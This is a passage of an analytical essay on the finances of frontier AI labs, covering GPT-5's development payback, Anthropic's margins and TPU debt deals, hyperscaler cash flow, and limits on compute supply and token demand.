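Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis to see how much its guesses mattered, repeating the calculation many times with each cost drawn at random from a plausible range. Ninety percent of the gross margins fell between 25 and 45 percent, and 90 percent of the operating margins fell between -30 and 10 percent. The largest sources of uncertainty included revenue, marketing, and the split of staff costs between research and operations.

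The gross margin is less informative than this range suggests. Epoch AI calculated inference costs from the reported full-year margin of 33 percent, so its result is essentially that figure, lowered slightly by $0.2 billion of other computing costs. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models.

Epoch AI next compared gross profit with research spending. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. Epoch AI counted only the money OpenAI spent between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and that of GPT-5 in August, which was about $5 billion. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it made $2 billion in gross profit, or 40% of that amount. At that rate OpenAI would have needed about ten months to recover the money, but it replaced GPT-5 after four months.

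### The March 2026 revision

In March 2026 Sevilla and colleagues revised the study after receiving new information and comments from people familiar with OpenAI's finances.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $3.2 billion | about $4 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $2.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 48% | about 30% |
| Operating margin, before research | -11% | about -5% |

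The main problem was the cost of serving free users. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $2 billion on marketing in the first half of 2025, far more than the $300 million reported for all of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the larger figure probably included compute for free users, since free access is OpenAI's main form of advertising. They took the cost of that compute out of marketing and raised their estimate of inference spending.

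The revision lowered total costs slightly, so the conclusion that OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs still held. The conclusion that GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs also held, by a wider margin, because gross profit fell from about $3 billion to $2 billion. But the revision weakened the case that running models is a good business in itself. It reduced the gross margin from 48 percent, which is not far below the 60 to 80 percent typical of software companies, to 30 percent.

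### How much depends on the assumptions

About 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 served free users. Counting the cost of that compute as marketing would have given OpenAI a gross margin of about 66 percent for the year, within the normal range for software. It would also have raised gross profit for the four months of GPT-5 to between $3.4 billion and $3.9 billion, still less than $5 billion. The finding that GPT-5 lost money over its lifetime therefore does not depend on how one classifies free users.

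Free users could also start to bring in money. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in the number of users. The low end would cover only half of the roughly $4 billion OpenAI spent serving free users in 2025.

The short window is a bigger weakness. Sevilla and colleagues tested a longer one by adding GPT-5.2, which earned about $2 billion in gross profit in its first three months. That brought total gross profit to $4 billion, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months might be enough to break even. But the window was short because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, so a lab cannot assume that its next model will sell for longer.

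Assigning research spending to a single model is harder still. The $5 billion excludes earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 built on, and it includes work that probably helped later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that any such division is arbitrary. The study's revenue figure for GPT-5 has a similar problem, since it includes sales that older products would have made anyway.

If we assume that each year's research pays off entirely in the next year's sales, we can compare whole years without dividing research spending among models. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's research spending grew 2.3x a year, which implies about $6.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about $4.3 billion, or 66 cents for each dollar of the previous year's research. That is better than GPT-5's 40 cents but still a loss. In 2026, OpenAI would need a gross margin of about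 43 percent on $35 billion of revenue to cover the $15 billion it spent on research in 2025. Altman's claim could therefore become true for OpenAI even while the company loses more than $10 billion a quarter.

Anthropic already passes this test. Its 2025 research cost at most $7 billion, counting all of its spending on staff and other items as research. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its entire compute bill by $14.4 billion. Cloud partners' share of sales might reduce that surplus to about $11 billion, still well above the research cost. The test is strict because the compute bill already includes the development of Anthropic's next models. Anthropic's results since the GPT-5 study have supported Amodei's claim, which looked doubtful when the study came out.

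### Moving research compute to customers

A lab that spends more on compute than it earns can raise money, cut its compute bill, or use some of its research chips to serve paying customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and earned about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on inference. If it had moved half of its research compute to inference and sold the extra capacity at the same margin, its revenue would have been about $7.9 billion, more than its $6.8 billion compute bill.

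This only works if there is unmet demand. In 2026 there probably was, since Anthropic was willing to pay extra for $5 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter. OpenAI may have had less, since its third-quarter growth came partly from aggressive price cuts, as Dina reports.

Anthropic may have shifted some compute from research to inference in 2026, but that alone cannot explain its improved finances. In the second quarter, it brought in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research. At its 2025 gross margin of 40 percent, counting only compute as a direct cost, it would have brought in only $1.67 even if it had done no research. Its margin must therefore have risen to at least 52 percent, or about 68 percent if research still took a third of its compute. More efficient inference probably helped. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the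 world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6x.

A lab could not use its research chips to serve customers for long without falling behind. GPT-5 lost its lead within months even though OpenAI was spending more than $1 billion a month on research. Pausing research would set a lab back less if every lab slowed down together, because existing models would stay competitive for longer. Anthropic appears to regard research as necessary. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

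## Whether borrowing and chip supply can sustain the growth

Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute bill, but most of that bill is rent. Before a lab can rent a data center, someone has to pay for the building, power equipment and chips, and the rent takes years to repay that investment. A lab that wants four times as much compute next year needs investors to spend the money now, while its revenue is still small. Growth therefore depends on how much investors will spend, and also on how many chips the industry can make.

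### How Anthropic's data centers got their money

In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build compute infrastructure in the United States. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson found almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the deals are a good test of whether investors will lend against revenue a lab does not yet have.

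The chips are Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows the money from investors, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks of chips. Investors provide the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

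The debt has three tranches, or groups of lenders with different claims:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | after A1 and A2 |

Broadcom's backstop is a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays the A1 and A2 lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Even if Anthropic defaulted with the full $30 billion outstanding, the racks would need to sell for only about $1 billion to repay those lenders' principal. The B lenders would get nothing from the sale until the A1 and A2 lenders had been repaid.

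The data centers are financed in a similar way. At five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, separate project companies borrowed the $15.2 billion to pay for construction. Fluidstack, which operates data centers, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return. Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent interest, 2 percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Hutcheson thinks lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

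He concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's revenue growth has since supported that conclusion in its own case. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $7 billion a year before interest. That was more than three quarters of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025, but about a tenth by the end of July 2026.

### Whose credit the lenders relied on

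Suppliers back 91 percent of the debt, so that portion reflects investors' confidence in Broadcom and Google at least as much as in Anthropic. The remaining $4.5 billion, the B tranche, is better evidence of confidence in Anthropic, because its lenders had no supplier's promise and risked a sum equal to half of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time.

The difference in interest rates is a rough guide to what Broadcom's promise is worth. B pays 2.75 points more than A2, which on $24 billion comes to $660 million a year. But A2 lenders get paid first, so they would have accepted a lower rate than B lenders even without Broadcom. Hutcheson therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound. The gap also does not show how much investors would have lent without a backstop. They might have lent the whole $34.5 billion for a few points more, or refused to go far beyond $4.5 billion at any rate.

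The lenders want to repeat the deal on a far larger scale. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe it as the first transaction on a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for customers including OpenAI. If each gigawatt cost as much as the first, that would take about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same share. Its exposure to each deal shrinks as the customer pays, but five-year leases signed by 2028 would largely overlap. Hutcheson expects a record of punctual payments to attract more lenders and make later deals cheaper. Those lenders may also have to lend without a supplier's guarantee.

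The structure has not been through a downturn either. If demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic could not pay its rent, other companies would probably want fewer TPUs too, so the racks would lose value just when lenders needed to sell them. Broadcom and Google would face these claims while their own AI sales were falling.

Recent prices for old chips are somewhat reassuring. Oracle told analysts in September 2026 that it had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in its latest quarter at a 20 percent higher price, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*. Most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle got these prices during a shortage, so they may not show what lenders would recover if they had to sell chips in a glut.

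### The hyperscalers' cash runs short

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Until recently, they could pay for it out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated that their capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. She totaled the quarterly figures from the regulatory filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and fitted a constant growth rate to each total. Capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent.

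The date depends somewhat on the method. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moves the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter. The projection also leaves out any extra cash that the new data centers might bring in, which could delay the crossing. It counts only cash payments, so it excludes finance leases, which require little cash at signing but commit a company to years of payments. Including them would bring the crossing forward.

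The five companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow at about the time Juniewicz projected. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives the free cash flow of four of the companies for the third quarter alone, and *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives Oracle's for June to August.

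| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already past | -$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | -$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | -$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | -$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | third quarter of 2026 | -$31.5 billion |

Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than their trends implied. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine paid to the European Union, but would have been negative even without the fine. Spending also rose faster than the trend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. A single quarter can mislead, however, and Amazon usually collects a lot of cash in the fourth quarter.

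These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because they amortize the cost of their data centers. All five were profitable when Juniewicz wrote. But they now have to find cash elsewhere. Ehsan reports that they cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over the nine months, which freed $68 billion but leaves little more to cut. Alphabet raised about $12 billion by selling shares and $29 billion from debt. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Some of Oracle's new customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, so they have to raise the money instead of Oracle.

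If both trends continued for another year, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow by 38 percent (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38), or more than $300 billion a year. Investors could probably supply that much to companies this profitable, but they have become warier. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes how Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported results, even though revenue beat expectations. S&P Global Ratings, which 王 cites, does not expect the hyperscalers' cash flow to recover until 2029. The labs will be looking for lenders for their own projects in the same years.

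### Longer projects

Factors other than money also held back construction. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity, according to Fitzgerald. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and a colleague argued that delays would slow compute growth more systematically.

Edelman and a colleague argue that nobody will spend a trillion dollars on chips at once without knowing what they will earn. Investors would rather increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what customers pay before taking the next one. But larger steps take longer. A lab can buy $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and spending $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five. The two estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a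 year to the wait.

They started from OpenAI's compute, then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but if lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase in investment, it would take until around 2035. The delay is five years, even though the increase is less than two tenfold steps, because the waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next. The result is sensitive to the one-year estimate, and later in the same essay they used eight months and called four plausible. They also noted that xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

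OpenAI has since grown faster than they assumed. They based their growth rate of 2.2x a year on its compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Its yearly spending has instead been roughly tripling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At 3x a year, spending would grow from $15 billion to $1 trillion in a little under four years, so without delays it would reach $1 trillion in 2029 instead of 2030.

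Longer lead times have therefore not slowed OpenAI yet. But the longest waits begin at a scale of tens of billions of dollars, which OpenAI has only just reached. Its plans suggest a modest slowdown. It expects data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5x a year over those two years, compared with 3x a year before.

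### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A lab can grow without waiting for a new data center by taking over chips that someone else has already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You worked out how long labs could keep growing this way. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

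As a naive illustration, suppose a frontier lab has 20 percent of the world's compute, and its compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Its share rises by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33), doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent in five. Long contracts tie up many of the remaining chips, and other frontier labs want them too.

The world's compute may also be growing more slowly than 3x a year. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The computing power of the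 Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the installed stock will soon grow at about the same rate, and the labs will run out of room sooner:

| Years from the start | Labs' share if world compute grows 3x | Labs' share if it grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
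| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | more than exists |
| 5 | 84% | more than exists |

After that, labs can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Josh You estimated that keeping up 4x growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. In 2025, by his figures, hyperscalers raised their spending by 70 percent and the stock of compute tripled. At that ratio, a 4x increase in compute would need 2.3 times the spending. If computing power per dollar improved by only 30 percent a year, which he gives as the historical rate, it would need about three times the spending.

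You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2027. Doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8 percent of the world's current output. He thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the labs' compute will grow more slowly. It would grow even with flat spending, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

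TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

### Demand for tokens

Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens is growing faster than the capacity to generate them, so a shortage could arrive before the labs are using all the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), they estimated how quickly Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run the large open model Kimi K2.6, and adjusted the estimate to match 111 benchmark runs. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, such as long coding sessions.

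This capacity was growing 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about 10x. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models that need little compute. Emberson and Sevilla also found that existing chips could still handle all the world's traffic if requests were short or of medium length. The strain came from long coding tasks, which also brought in much of the labs' new revenue.

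They expected a shortage to raise the price of using the largest models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. By May, rental prices for chips had already risen about 30 percent in 2026. A shortage lets a lab charge customers more, but the lab also has to pay more for any compute it has not already secured. Lenders benefit because the shortage keeps up the value of the chips that serve as collateral for their loans.

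### Different dates and real disagreements

Hutcheson and You are writing about different periods, so both could be right. Hutcheson asks whether one lab can raise money for its next data centers, while You asks what happens once the leading labs use most of the world's chips. In his example, that happens around 2030, or around 2029 with slower chip sales. Anthropic could finance every project it wants until then and still be limited by the chip supply.

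Juniewicz's result falls between the two. In the deals Hutcheson describes, outside investors supply the cash, backed by Google's credit. This works best when Google has cash to spare, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was raising money itself. Hutcheson's projection is consistent with Juniewicz's conclusion, but it is a reason not to extend that conclusion far beyond the near term.

The lead-time essay conflicts with Hutcheson's evidence. Edelman and the colleague expected investors to wait for the returns on one step before paying for the next. But Anthropic's lenders committed tens of billions of dollars before the revenue arrived, relying on signed leases and suppliers' guarantees. Investors have even less need to wait during a shortage, because they can see from rising rents that demand exists. The evidence is therefore against the essay at the scale of $50 billion, but nobody has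 yet tried investing at the scale of $300 billion, where the essay predicts the longest delays.
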